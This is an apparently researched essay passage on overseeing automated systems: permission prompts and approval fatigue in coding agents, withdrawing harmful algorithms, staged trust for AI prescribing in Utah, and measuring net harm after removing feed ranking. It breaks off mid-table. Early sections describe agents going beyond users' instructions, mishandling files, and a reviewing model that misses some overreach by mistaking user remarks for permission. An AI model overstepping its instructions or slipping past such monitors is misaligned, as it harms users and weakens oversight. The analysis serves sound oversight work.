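Today's agents most often pause to ask for permission. A coding agent, for example, shows a command and waits for the user to approve it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users approve them without reading.

In an experiment described in the same announcement, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users, and Anthropic published the result to justify a product change. But even if people refused three times as often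 when their own files were at risk, they would still approve most of the dangerous commands.

People's own accounts suggest that many don't read permission requests carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved them by default. In a smaller study, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they clicked "Always Allow" just to get rid of the requests.

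Reading a request carefully doesn't always help, because it may not show what the command will do. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of 290 reports of agents mishandling files, the user's review contributed to 105 incidents. Users had turned on automatic approval in 80 of them, and 31 involved requests that didn't show the command's effect. For example, a request to run "setup.py" looks routine but doesn't show what the script contains.

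Limiting an agent's permissions can reduce the number of approval requests. Anthropic reported 84% fewer in Claude Code when the agent could act freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little damage, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). A session with 100 requests would then have 16, well below the 50 after which testers in the experiment caught only 5% of dangerous commands. But the testers caught only 17% even when fresh, so fewer requests would not be enough.

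In August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking users for permission by default on its individual and team plans and had a second model review commands instead. In the experiment, this model blocked 937 of the dangerous commands, or 89%. The testers refused only six that it would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total to 943. There seems to be little reason to keep asking a tired user to spot obvious danger.

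The second model is less good at judging what the user has agreed to. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. Anthropic still recommends careful human review for high-stakes changes.

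### How habits change with experience

Experienced users of Claude Code rely more on automatic approval and on interrupting the agent. Growing trust is one explanation, but Anthropic notes that some of these users may have been adjusting the product to suit preferences they already had. Boredom is another explanation. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, a third of practitioners said they had become less careful about requests over time.

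By June 2026, Anthropic had found that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission requests turned off. An owner should therefore not treat repeated approval as a considered preference, or make a permanent "yes" the easiest way to stop the questions. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a better alternative, in which "Always Allow" applies only within a specific limit, such as sending email to addresses within the user's company.

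When the user has a preference, a well-placed pause works better than relying on the user to interrupt the agent. Interrupting works only if the user notices in time that the agent is about to choose. Six of the eight people in Zhou and colleagues' first study said they were still unsure when to check, even though they could take over at any moment.

### When a pause returns a choice

Asking for approval makes the user responsible for the result, whether or not they had any real influence over it. If an agent shows a command that the user can't interpret, and the only alternative to approving it is to stop work, the user gains little from being asked. The request does give the agent's owner a record that the user agreed, which makes it easier to blame the user when something goes wrong.

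A pause gives the user more of a choice if it shows the options, how they differ and what will happen next. Claude Code's users approved nearly every command but rejected 39% of the plans it proposed. Plans come up less often and leave more room for taste, so the difference isn't due only to presentation. Still, it shows that people who approve one kind of request without much thought will object to another.

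In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The requests described each action in plain language. People who decided on each action individually blocked 60% of the seven, much higher than the share of dangerous commands that the testers blocked. The tasks and the people differed too much for a direct comparison, but the clear descriptions and short session probably helped.

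Another group wrote standing rules first, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. This group blocked only 40% of the seven actions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions the agent asked about. Yan added some people to this group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start. People in all the groups felt highly in control, so an owner can't use that feeling to judge whether a pause works.

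Not all of these approvals were mistakes. One of the unrequested actions was buying travel insurance for $12, and some people may have welcomed the offer. The approval rate alone doesn't show whether people wanted an action or approved it without reading the request.

What people end up with is more informative. Peng and colleagues measured how varied their users' choices were with

$$D=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,$$

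where $p_i$ is the share of users who ended up with option $i$. If everyone gets the same product, $D$ is 0. It was 1.58 with Morae, 0.86 with Operator and 0.22 with the agent Morae was based on. Variety isn't proof of good choices, because people clicking at random would also produce it, but the users' choices also matched their preferences more often with Morae.

The company with the travel agent could apply the same idea. If the agent asked an employee to approve one flight at £214, the employee would learn nothing about the others. The agent could instead show three flights with their prices and arrival times, plus a way to see more so that the employee isn't limited to its selection. If 98% of employees then chose the first flight, either the agent would be predicting their preferences very well or they wouldn't be reading the options. The company could find out which by changing the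 order for some employees and checking whether they still chose the flight the agent would have listed first.

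## Carrying out a withdrawal and deciding when automation may return

Withdrawing a model that has decided thousands of cases takes more planning than having an agent ask an employee to choose a flight, which changes only one step of one task. Other software may depend on the model, and its past decisions stay in force after someone switches it off.

### How owners came to abandon 24 algorithms

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 contested algorithms to see how organisations reach this point. They started with cases they already knew, searched three AI incident databases, asked experts, and looked specifically for cases outside the United States and Europe. They then picked cases from different fields that had enough public documents to build a timeline, and stopped when new cases no longer revealed new themes. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 algorithms.

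The study included only cases with enough documents, so its 60% figure doesn't show how often campaigns against algorithms succeed in general. A firm that quietly switched off a model, or ignored complaints that no journalist wrote about, would have left too few documents to be included. The researchers also counted an algorithm as abandoned even if only one of the organisations using it had dropped it.

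"The Fall of an Algorithm" divides the process of abandoning an algorithm into six phases, which can repeat or overlap. In discovery, people learn that an algorithm exists or that it does harm. Critics then investigate it (diagnosis), publicise what they find (dissemination) and argue with the owner (dialogue), until someone decides what to do (decision). In the last phase, "death", the owner moves to another way of working, and the people affected may seek redress. Publicity can speed up the process. Two weeks after a critical Associated Press story, Oregon decided to stop a four-year pilot of a tool that predicted which children were at risk of maltreatment.

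Owners chose to abandon most of the algorithms in the study, and many had tried to repair them first. Few publicly explained why they stopped, so it is hard to know how often repair had failed and how often the owner was just tired of the criticism.

When a court or regulator forced the decision, it took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, an algorithm had cut people's home care benefits. Their lawyers spent over $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of work, about a year for one person, to reach a settlement that guaranteed people their original budgets. After a court invalidated the Arkansas algorithm described earlier, the state paid $460,000 to three plaintiffs, but hundreds of others with similar cuts got nothing. The vendor that developed the algorithm paid none of the settlement. In the Netherlands, a court ordered the government to stop using an algorithm that looked for benefits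 fraud because it violated people's right to privacy. The Dutch government also paid €30,000 to each family that an algorithm had falsely accused of such fraud.

Even these partial remedies were unusual. Most owners in the study left past decisions in place and compensated no one. As far as the researchers could tell, employers did not look again at the job applicants an algorithm had rejected, and Oregon did not reopen child welfare investigations it had closed.

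### The steps of a withdrawal

Suppose a housing association uses a model to decide how urgent each tenant's repair request is. The model rates many non-English requests as routine, so some families wait weeks for heating. The association decides that staff should judge urgency instead.

A withdrawal should start with a list of everything the model does. A model that rates the urgency of repair requests might also merge duplicates, alert the emergency line when someone mentions gas, and send its scores to a program that plans the electricians' week. Switching it off would stop all of this. OpenAI lost a safeguard this way when it withdrew ChatGPT's router from free users. The people who built the model may have forgotten some of its uses, so engineers should also check which programs have read its output over the past month.

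The association then has to staff the fallback. If 2,000 requests arrive each week and each takes six minutes to judge, the work takes 200 hours, which requires six people working 35 hours each. With only four people, the backlog would grow by 600 requests a week, and tenants might wait longer than they did under the model. A fixed rule could reduce the work. If tenants picked the problem from a translated list, and the association always treated a lack of heating or water as urgent, the rule might settle half the requests, and three people could judge the rest.

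Some owners arrange a human fallback too late. Johnson and colleagues describe officials scrambling to train human assessors after courts had ruled against benefits algorithms. The US National Eating Disorders Association fired its hotline staff shortly before activists revealed that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice, so the people most able to take over were gone when it withdrew Tessa. Owners can avoid this by budgeting for a fallback while the model still works.

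Tenants need to know what has changed, how long an answer will now take and how to ask for a review. A private reply to one person who complains is not enough. When a Zoom user's tweet that virtual backgrounds worked badly on darker skin went viral, the company invited him to a call. The call reassured him, but nobody else learned what Zoom had promised.

The model may also remain in use elsewhere. Palo Alto dropped PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen, but dozens of other US cities had contracts with the company. A month after the Los Angeles police stopped using the program, the company changed its name to Geolitica. Another police technology firm later bought some of its intellectual property and still maintains versions of the program. The housing association can't stop a vendor from selling the model to others, but it can tell other landlords about the fault. It should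 also find every copy of the model and every stored score in its own systems. Its next model could learn the same mistake if trained on the old urgency ratings.

Owners probably skip reopening past decisions more often than any other step, partly because the work looks endless. The association handled 104,000 requests last year, and reviewing all of them would take 10,400 hours. But if only 8% were not in English, it could review those in 832 hours, or about six months of one person's time. It could also check a few hundred of the others at random, in case the fault affects requests in English too. A review can't undo a family's three weeks without heating, but the association could repay what they spent on electric heaters.

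Reviewers will also find people who gained from the model's errors, such as a tenant who got a new tap before their turn. Taking those gains back would punish people for the owner's mistake. England avoided this by letting A-level students keep the higher of their two grades. Correcting errors only in people's favour is easier when the remedy is money than when it is something in limited supply, such as university places.

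Finally, the association should write down the fault, the evidence for it, the alternatives it considered and who made the decision. Otherwise, a new manager might buy a similar model in two years without knowing why the association withdrew the last one. If the model were endangering people, though, the association should stop it from rating urgency that day and do the other steps afterwards, as long as the gas alerts kept working.

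### Withdrawals within days

Meta withdrew the Instagram image tool described earlier just three days after announcing it. People who didn't want others to use their public photos had to opt out in their settings, and two days after the announcement, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA urged its members to do so. Meta removed the feature the next day and said it had "missed the mark", according to Fox Business' *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*.

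Meta kept its other new AI tools on Instagram, including more than 30 effects that used the same image model, Muse Image. This was sensible, because people objected to the default, not the model. Meta could also have kept the feature for people who had agreed to let others use their photos.

Google withdrew a feature even faster. The Next Web's *Big Tech keeps shipping AI features it has to yank days later* reports that the company added an image generator to Google Earth on a Thursday and removed it on Friday, after people had used it to fake a nuclear plant in Iran and a bomb crater beside a hospital in Gaza.

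Both companies noticed the problem and acted, which many owners in the study of 40 algorithms did not do. But new features are easy to remove because little depends on them yet, and Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were generally abandoned faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Simple tests would probably have revealed both problems before launch. Meta had built an opt-out, so it must have expected some objections, and a survey of a few hundred Instagram users would probably have shown how strong they were. A Google employee who spent an hour trying to fake a satellite picture of a disaster would probably have succeeded. The speed of these withdrawals therefore seems to reflect missing tests more than good monitoring, unless the companies knew about the risks and launched anyway.

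According to The Next Web, companies generally launch features first and retreat after a backlash. That may be true, but features that companies fixed or dropped during testing don't make the news. An owner can judge its own record by checking who found each fault and whether anyone could have found it before launch.

A smaller launch can limit harm more than a fast withdrawal. Suppose a feature has 100 million users and harms one in 100,000 of them each day. Launching it to everyone and withdrawing it after three days causes 3,000 harms, while launching it to 1% of users and withdrawing it after a week causes 70.

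Outsiders can sometimes find a fault before a system launches. In Missouri, legal aid groups and researchers worked with home care nurses to estimate how a proposed algorithm for allocating care would affect 1,200 patients. Johnson and colleagues found that some owners who announced their plans early dropped the algorithm before it could harm anyone.

### Conditions for bringing a model back

If the housing association hopes to use its model again, it should set the conditions for bringing it back when it withdraws it. If it waits, the people who want the model back will be tempted to choose a test that the model can pass.

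The conditions for restoring automation should describe the fault precisely enough that engineers know what to fix and can test the result, as in "the model rated 30% of urgent requests in other languages as routine" rather than "the model was biased." After outside investigators found flaws in the sepsis model described earlier, its maker, Epic, changed the data it used and what it predicted, and recommended training it on each hospital's own patients. A hospital could check whether these changes reduced missed cases.

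The new model should be required to do at least as well as the fallback, since beating the old model may not be enough. Suppose the association's staff miss 6% of urgent requests in languages other than English. The association could test the new model on 300 such requests that were not in its training data, and require it to miss no more than 18. A model with a true miss rate of 10% would pass this test only about 1% of the time, while one with a rate of 4% would pass more than 95% of the time. The association should also test requests in English, in case the repair has made the model worse at those.

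A model that passes a test on old requests may still fail on new ones, so the association should then try it on a few cases. For a month, the model could rate new requests while staff keep making the decisions without seeing its ratings. If the model and staff mostly agree, and staff were wrong in many of the cases where they disagreed, the model could start deciding requests for one neighbourhood.

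The association also needs a date for reviewing the evidence, even if the model isn't ready by then. Without one, a temporary removal can become permanent just because nobody raises the subject again. On that date, the association can restore the model, extend the trial or give up on the model. It should also be ready to find that the staff do something the model can't. A person who reads repair requests all day might notice that six flats in one building have reported damp. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) raises the question of what else the older, slower process was doing in the case of AI that renews prescriptions.

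Some removals should be permanent. If the owner withdrew an automated decision because the right choice depended on what the user wanted, as with Twitter's photo crops, a model that passed an accuracy test would not resolve the objection.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah is testing a way to give an AI system more freedom in stages. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reported that the state had approved an AI from Nolla Health to write first prescriptions for acne under physician oversight. Nolla's AI is not returning from a withdrawal, but an owner could restore a withdrawn model the same way.

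The AI can choose only from preapproved topical treatments, and it doesn't treat severe acne, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The table follows the company's description in ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
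| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every escalation or side effect | Not specified |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives a stricter schedule, with daily reviews in the second stage and a weekly sample in the third. To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

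This meets most of the conditions for a return. There is a test, a small trial and an end date, and the company can't promote its own AI to the next stage. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also bars Nolla from using its terms of service to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

The thresholds are less demanding than they look, because the numbers are small. Suppose each of the first 100 patients gets one prescription. An AI that truly agrees with physicians 90% of the time would still have about a 6% chance of reaching 95%. One that truly agrees 96% of the time, which is roughly what Nolla reports from earlier cases, would fail about one time in five. The safety threshold is even weaker evidence. If a treatment seriously harms a share $r$ of patients, the chance of seeing no such harm among $n$ patients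 is

$$(1-r)^n.$$

If a harm affects one patient in 1,000, there is a 61% chance that none of 500 patients will experience it. Reaching the third stage would therefore show that serious harm is not common, but not that it is very rare. That evidence may be good enough for acne creams, but not for drugs that can kill.

Agreement also measures whether physicians accept a prescription, not whether the patient's skin improves. If physicians see the AI's choice before making their own, they may approve something they would not have prescribed, so it would be better for them to choose first. Outside checks matter because one of the physicians overseeing the pilot is also Nolla's chief medical adviser. The contract allows the company to share data with state-vetted auditors.

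State approval doesn't settle whether the pilot is legal. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, points out that a state can waive its own rules but not federal ones, and asks whether the AI is a medical device that needs federal review.

### A slower trial with more kinds of medicine

Utah's earlier pilot shows how long such stages can take. Since January 2026, an AI from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew about 190 medicines. Physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before the prescriptions go out, and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Nonalgorithmic. Counting each group separately is a good idea because success with blood pressure pills is weak evidence about asthma inhalers, but it slows the trial. Patients made 2,317 requests between January and September, and the AI completed fewer than 600 of them. If the 2,317 requests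 had been spread evenly across ten groups, no group would have reached 250.

After about three months, practitioners still had to authorise every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The office had heard of no serious safety incidents, though outside testers had found possible ways to abuse the system. The office had little evidence of benefits because it had planned to measure most of them in later stages. Checking safety first makes sense, but it means the state can't yet tell whether the benefits justify months of physicians' time.

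On 20 April, the state's medical licensing board sent a letter strongly recommending that the trial be suspended, as Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program* reports. Eleven of the board's 14 members had signed it, according to the state's reply a day later, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The trial continued. The board may have been too cautious, but an owner should decide before a trial begins whose objection would be enough to stop it.

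### What a sample can miss

In the third stage of Nolla's pilot, most prescriptions reach patients without a physician ever looking at them. If reviewers check a random 10%, and a fault has affected $k$ patients, the chance that they have seen none of those cases is $0.9^k$. That chance is 66% after four patients and doesn't fall below 10% until the 22nd. On average, ten patients will have received a faulty prescription by the time one of them turns up in the sample. That average is the same however rare the fault is, but a rarer fault takes longer to reach ten patients. Checking the sample monthly instead of weekly adds to the delay.

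Reviewers also have to be able to recognise the fault. If they see only the same face scans and questionnaire as the AI, they can't notice a medicine that the patient forgot to mention. Reviewing every reported side effect helps, but some patients will stop using the cream and never report anything.

A sample of prescriptions leaves out everyone who didn't get one. If the AI wrongly tells someone they don't need treatment and doesn't refer them to a physician, the case can't appear in the sample. To find these errors, Nolla would also have to sample the people it turned away.

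Reviewing a sample can also miss errors that affect small groups. Suppose physicians review 200 prescriptions a month, 3% of patients have very dark skin, and the AI makes mistakes on 10% of those patients. The sample will contain about six of them, and there is a 53% chance that the AI was right about all six. Reviewing every prescription for small groups, and fewer for everyone else, would find the problem sooner with the same amount of work. The company should also temporarily return to reviewing every case whenever it changes the model.

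Trust granted in stages must also be reversible. If the sample reveals a serious error, physicians should go back to approving every prescription of that kind until someone finds the cause. This requires spare physician time. At 2,000 prescriptions a month, physicians who had been reviewing 200 could suddenly have to approve all 2,000, and each would need two physicians if the company returned to the first stage. If Nolla could not find enough physicians, it would have to stop accepting new patients or let the faulty AI prescribe alone.

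## Measuring whether harm fell

Reviewing a sample of decisions shows how often they were right, but not whether people are better off since the owner stopped using a model to make them. A fall in complaints may not show this either.

Suppose a pharmacy app uses a model to decide when to reorder each user's regular medicines. The model sometimes orders medicines that people have stopped taking, so the owner switches it off for a random half of the app's 200,000 users, who now place their own orders. Over the next three months, the users who still have the model get 300 wrong deliveries. Those without it still get 180, because some prescriptions are out of date, and 70 of these users run out of medicine because they forget to order.

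Someone who receives the wrong medicine can blame the pharmacy, but someone who forgot to order will probably blame themselves. If 10% of people complain about a wrong delivery and only 1% complain about an order they forgot, the app gets 30 complaints from users with the model and about 19 from users without it. Complaints are therefore 38% lower without the model, although harm is only 17% lower. If 150 people had forgotten to order, harm would have been higher without the model than with it, but users without it would still have made only about 20 complaints.

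Complaints can also make a good removal look bad. People who liked a feature notice when it is gone and complain, as ChatGPT's users did when GPT-4o disappeared, but people who would have received a wrong delivery don't know that the removal prevented it.

### Net harm

The owner needs to know the total harm with the fallback minus the total harm with the automation. Let $A$ be the harm with the automation. With the fallback, let $R$ be the harm of the old kind that remains, $D$ the displaced harm, and $B$ the value of the benefits people have lost. The change is

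$$\Delta=(R+D+B)-A,$$

and the removal has helped if $\Delta$ is negative. If every event is equally bad and the model had no benefits, $\Delta$ for the pharmacy is $(180+70)-300=-50$. An owner who counted only wrong deliveries would report a drop of 120, but the net drop is 50.

Chance could explain some of that drop. When harmful events are rare and independent, the variance of a count is about equal to the count. The standard error of the net drop is therefore $\sqrt{300+250}\approx 23.5$, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 4 to 96. The apparent drop of 120 is misleading, but it looks more certain because its interval, 77 to 163, is farther from zero.

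The lower end of the net interval is close to zero. If some users received several wrong deliveries each, the events would not be independent, and the true variance could be larger. Doubling it would widen the interval to between −15 and 115, which includes zero. The owner was also somewhat lucky to get a clear result, because if the true drop is 50, a trial of this size produces an interval above zero only about 57% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 175,000 users in each group.

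Forgotten orders and wrong deliveries may not be equally bad either. Running out of heart tablets could be much worse than receiving a box that nobody needs. If a forgotten order is on average 1.7 times as bad as a wrong delivery, removing the automated decision did not reduce total harm.

Finally, the model saved people time. Removing it prevented one harmful event for every 2,000 users. If ordering for themselves takes each user three minutes over the three months, those 2,000 users together spend 100 hours to prevent one event. That is worthwhile if a wrong delivery can put someone in hospital, but not if the box usually just goes back to the pharmacy.

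### Holdouts, rollouts and before-and-after comparisons

The pharmacy kept the model for a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout group. A holdout is usually the best comparison because a flu season or a news story affects users with and without the model alike.

A small holdout leaves fewer people exposed to a known fault, but it can be too small to show whether harm fell. If the pharmacy had kept the model for only 10,000 of its 200,000 users, it would have expected just 30 wrong deliveries in that group. The interval for the net drop per 100,000 users would have run from about −60 to 160. If the harm is too serious to leave anyone exposed, the owner can keep the model running without carrying out its decisions and count the wrong orders it would have placed. This works less well when people would have caught some of those orders in time.

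Holdouts are less reliable when users affect one another. If a social network stops ranking posts for 1% of users, they still see posts by people who have learned which posts rank well. The holdout measures the effect of removing ranking for a few users, which may differ from the effect of removing it for everyone.

In a staggered rollout, the owner removes the decision one place at a time and compares the places that have changed with those still waiting. This can capture effects that spread between people, but harm may already have been changing at different rates in different places. Suppose wrong deliveries fall from 300 to 240 in the north, where the pharmacy has switched the model off, and from 200 to 170 in the south, where it hasn't. If deliveries in the north would otherwise have fallen by 30 too, the removal prevented 30 wrong deliveries. If they would have fallen by the same percentage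 as in the south, 15%, it prevented only 15. Two periods of data aren't enough to tell which assumption is right. Earlier data would help, and so would choosing the order of the regions at random.

The number of places in a trial also matters more than the number of people. Mosseri (2018), in *Ending the Explore Feed Test*, announced the end of a six-country trial in which Facebook gave people one feed for friends and family and another for posts from pages. An election or a big news story in one country could have affected all the results from there, however many people took part, so the trial was in some ways closer to a sample of six.

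A before-and-after comparison needs no second group, which makes it easy to run but also easy to get wrong. Owners tend to act when harm is at its worst. If the pharmacy averages 300 wrong deliveries a quarter, chance alone will move the count between about 265 and 335. An owner who switches the model off after a quarter with 335 should expect about 35 fewer in the next quarter even if the removal does nothing. The comparison is also unreliable if the owner changes how it counts harm, as Meta later did.

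### Facebook without ranking

Feed ranking is a good place to look for better evidence, because companies and outside researchers have switched it off for randomly chosen users.

In February 2018, a Facebook researcher all but shut off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users. *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment* (Kantrowitz, 2021) reported on a leaked account of the test, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* (2021) quotes the main results. Engagement among these users dropped significantly, and they hid 50% more posts. They also spent more time scrolling to find something interesting and saw more ads, so Facebook earned more money from them.

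The revenue gain is evidence against the view that Facebook ranks posts purely to make money. But the gain might not have lasted, since people who can't find anything interesting may eventually leave, as Techdirt acknowledges. The rise in hidden posts is decent evidence that people disliked the feed, but it provides little evidence about false or violent posts, which were the more serious complaint about ranking.

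The fallback was also worse than it needed to be. People saw twice as many posts from public pages they didn't follow, often because a friend had commented on one. Facebook's ranking had limited these posts because users often complained about their quality. Switching off ranking removed this useful filter, much as switching off the housing association's model would have stopped its gas alerts. A chronological feed limited to accounts people followed might have done better.

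*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin) describes an internal presentation from May 2018 that suggests another problem with such tests. Its author, a Facebook employee, thought ranking was probably good and noted that usage "immediately drops" without it, but also argued that under ranking, adding friends whose posts you don't want has almost no downside, because you will rarely see those posts. Some colleagues disagreed. If the employee was right, people who had built up long friend lists under ranking would get a worse chronological feed than people who had never had ranking. A test would have to last long enough for them to prune their lists before it showed what using Facebook without ranking is like.

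### Chronological feeds in the 2020 election

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes a more public version of the experiment, run with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 US election. Some consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a feed with the newest posts first, while others kept the usual ranking.

The chronological feed substantially reduced the time people spent on both platforms. Guess and colleagues found that people also saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, but less content on Facebook that was uncivil or contained slurs. Whether an owner would have called this a success depends on whether they were more concerned about abuse or misinformation. To use the formula for net harm, someone must first decide how bad an insult is relative to a false story.

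In another experiment from the same project, researchers removed only Facebook's reshare option. People then saw significantly less news from untrustworthy sources and less political news overall, according to Fortune (2023). This fits with Facebook's own finding that false material was unusually common among reshared posts. If misinformation is the main worry, removing reshares looks better than switching off ranking.

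The chronological feed had no measurable effect on polarisation. Ranking may still affect politics, though many people took such results as evidence that it doesn't. Everyone else's feed was still ranked, so the study couldn't show what would happen if Meta stopped ranking for the whole country. Feelings about political parties also change slowly, so participants may not have had enough time to change theirs.

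Meta's part in the work is another worry. Fortune reports that the researchers say the company exerted no control over their findings. But a platform can change its ranking during a study without the researchers knowing. If Meta made its usual feed more cautious around the election, the chronological feed would have looked worse by comparison than in an ordinary month.

The most interesting criticism is that switching ranking off after years of use can't show how ranking originally affected people. A later experiment on X tested this directly.

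### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026) without X's cooperation. They could do this because X let users choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. In the summer of 2023, they paid US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Before it began, 76% had been using the ranked feed, the default, and 24% the chronological one, so random assignment switched ranking on for some people and off for others.

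The table shows the difference that switching made, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Ranking switched on | Ranking switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | +5.2 | −1.6 |
| Prioritised issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considered the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
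| Did not view Ukraine's president positively | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Followed any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects in the middle column are statistically significant, and none in the last column is. That alone doesn't prove the two switches had unequal effects, because one result can fall just inside the threshold and another just outside. But the gap is large. On an index of all the policy and current-events questions, switching ranking on moved people 0.124 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If the effect were reversible, switching it off should have moved the second group back by about as much. That group moved 0.017 the other way, which is indistinguishable from zero. The published margins of error imply a 95% interval of roughly 0.05 to 0.24 for the gap between 0.124 and the second group's result, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

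Gauthier and colleagues think the accounts people follow explain much of it. X's ranking showed people more posts by political activists and far fewer by news organisations. Some people who newly received the ranked feed began following conservative activists, and those follows remain after ranking stops. The researchers found that if these people had gone back to the chronological feed, it would have contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the chronological feeds of people who had never switched.

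Another possible explanation is that the people on the chronological feed had deliberately avoided ranking and may react to it differently. The experiment randomized who switched, but not which feed people had used before. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits made little difference, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that traits they couldn't observe, such as a desire for control, may matter. Giving new users a random feed from their first day would be a cleaner test, since none of them would have used either feed before.

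Study co-author Widmer told PsyPost that the effects are also small by the usual conventions, though they appeared after only seven weeks. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty, their feelings about the two parties, or their wellbeing. The results apply to X in 2023, and another platform's ranking could push people in a different direction or have no effect.

Whether any of this is harm is also debatable. Someone who cares more about immigration after reading about it may be glad of the change. Those who object would probably say that X moved people's opinions without their knowledge, which would be just as troubling if the shift had been to the left. An owner needs to decide which outcomes count as harm before seeing the results, or people will classify them according to their politics.

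The study suggests that $R$ can stay high long after the model is removed, because people still follow accounts it led them to. Switching off ranking would not have undone those follows. X could have shown people which accounts they had followed after seeing them in the ranked feed and asked whether to keep them. If a removal appears to do nothing, that doesn't prove the model was harmless, and the owner may still need to clean up its lasting effects.

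### When changing the ranking did more

The strongest evidence that a feed can change how people feel about the other party comes from an experiment that changed the ranking rather than removing it. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. The researchers used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved those posts up or down in people's feeds. This changed people's feelings about the opposing party, which neither Meta's chronological feed nor X's had done.

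Moving hostile posts down is a repair that targets the posts causing the problem, while a chronological feed shows a hostile post to everyone who logs in soon after someone writes it. But no experiment compared the two approaches directly, and ten days is too short to know whether the effect lasts.

Showing people less offensive content doesn't always change how they behave. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. Seeing fewer insults is a benefit in itself, but an owner who hoped that people would also write fewer would have to measure that separately.

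### Meta's cut in automated moderation

In January 2025, Meta withdrew automation on a much larger scale, without publishing a randomised comparison. It kept using software to search Facebook and Instagram for illegal and high-severity material, but for less severe violations it began to rely more on users reporting a post first.

Meta's reason was that the software made too many mistakes. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that in December 2024, when the company was removing millions of items a day, one or two in every ten removals may have been wrong. By the end of March 2025, Meta had cut mistakes in the United States by half, though Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* notes that the company didn't explain how it had calculated that figure. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction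 at more than 75%.

Meta turned off some of the systems that made the most mistakes while it worked on them. At the same time, it repaired other systems by requiring more confidence, and sometimes several layers of review, before they could take a post down. The figures don't separate the effects of removal and repair, so they can't show how much the removal contributed.

SMEX, a digital rights group, objects that Meta made fewer mistakes partly because it was looking for fewer violations. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, of which 850 break the rules. It then becomes more cautious and removes 500, of which 450 break the rules. Wrongful removals fall from 150 to 50, but another 400 harmful posts stay up. The change is worthwhile only if wrongly removing a post is at least four times as bad as leaving a harmful one up. Appeals would also fall, as they did at Meta, because there would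 be fewer removals to appeal.

Meta now publishes its precision, which Meta's *Precision* (2025) defines as the share of removed content that really broke the rules. According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), precision averaged about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. In the example, precision rises from 85% to 90%, but a reader couldn't learn about the 400 extra posts from that figure.

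Finding those requires looking at prevalence, Meta's estimate of how much of what people view breaks its rules. Meta reported little change for most kinds of content. The prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly in early 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%. Violent and graphic content rose more. The explanations in the table are Meta's, from its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) and *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

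| Quarter | Violent and graphic content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
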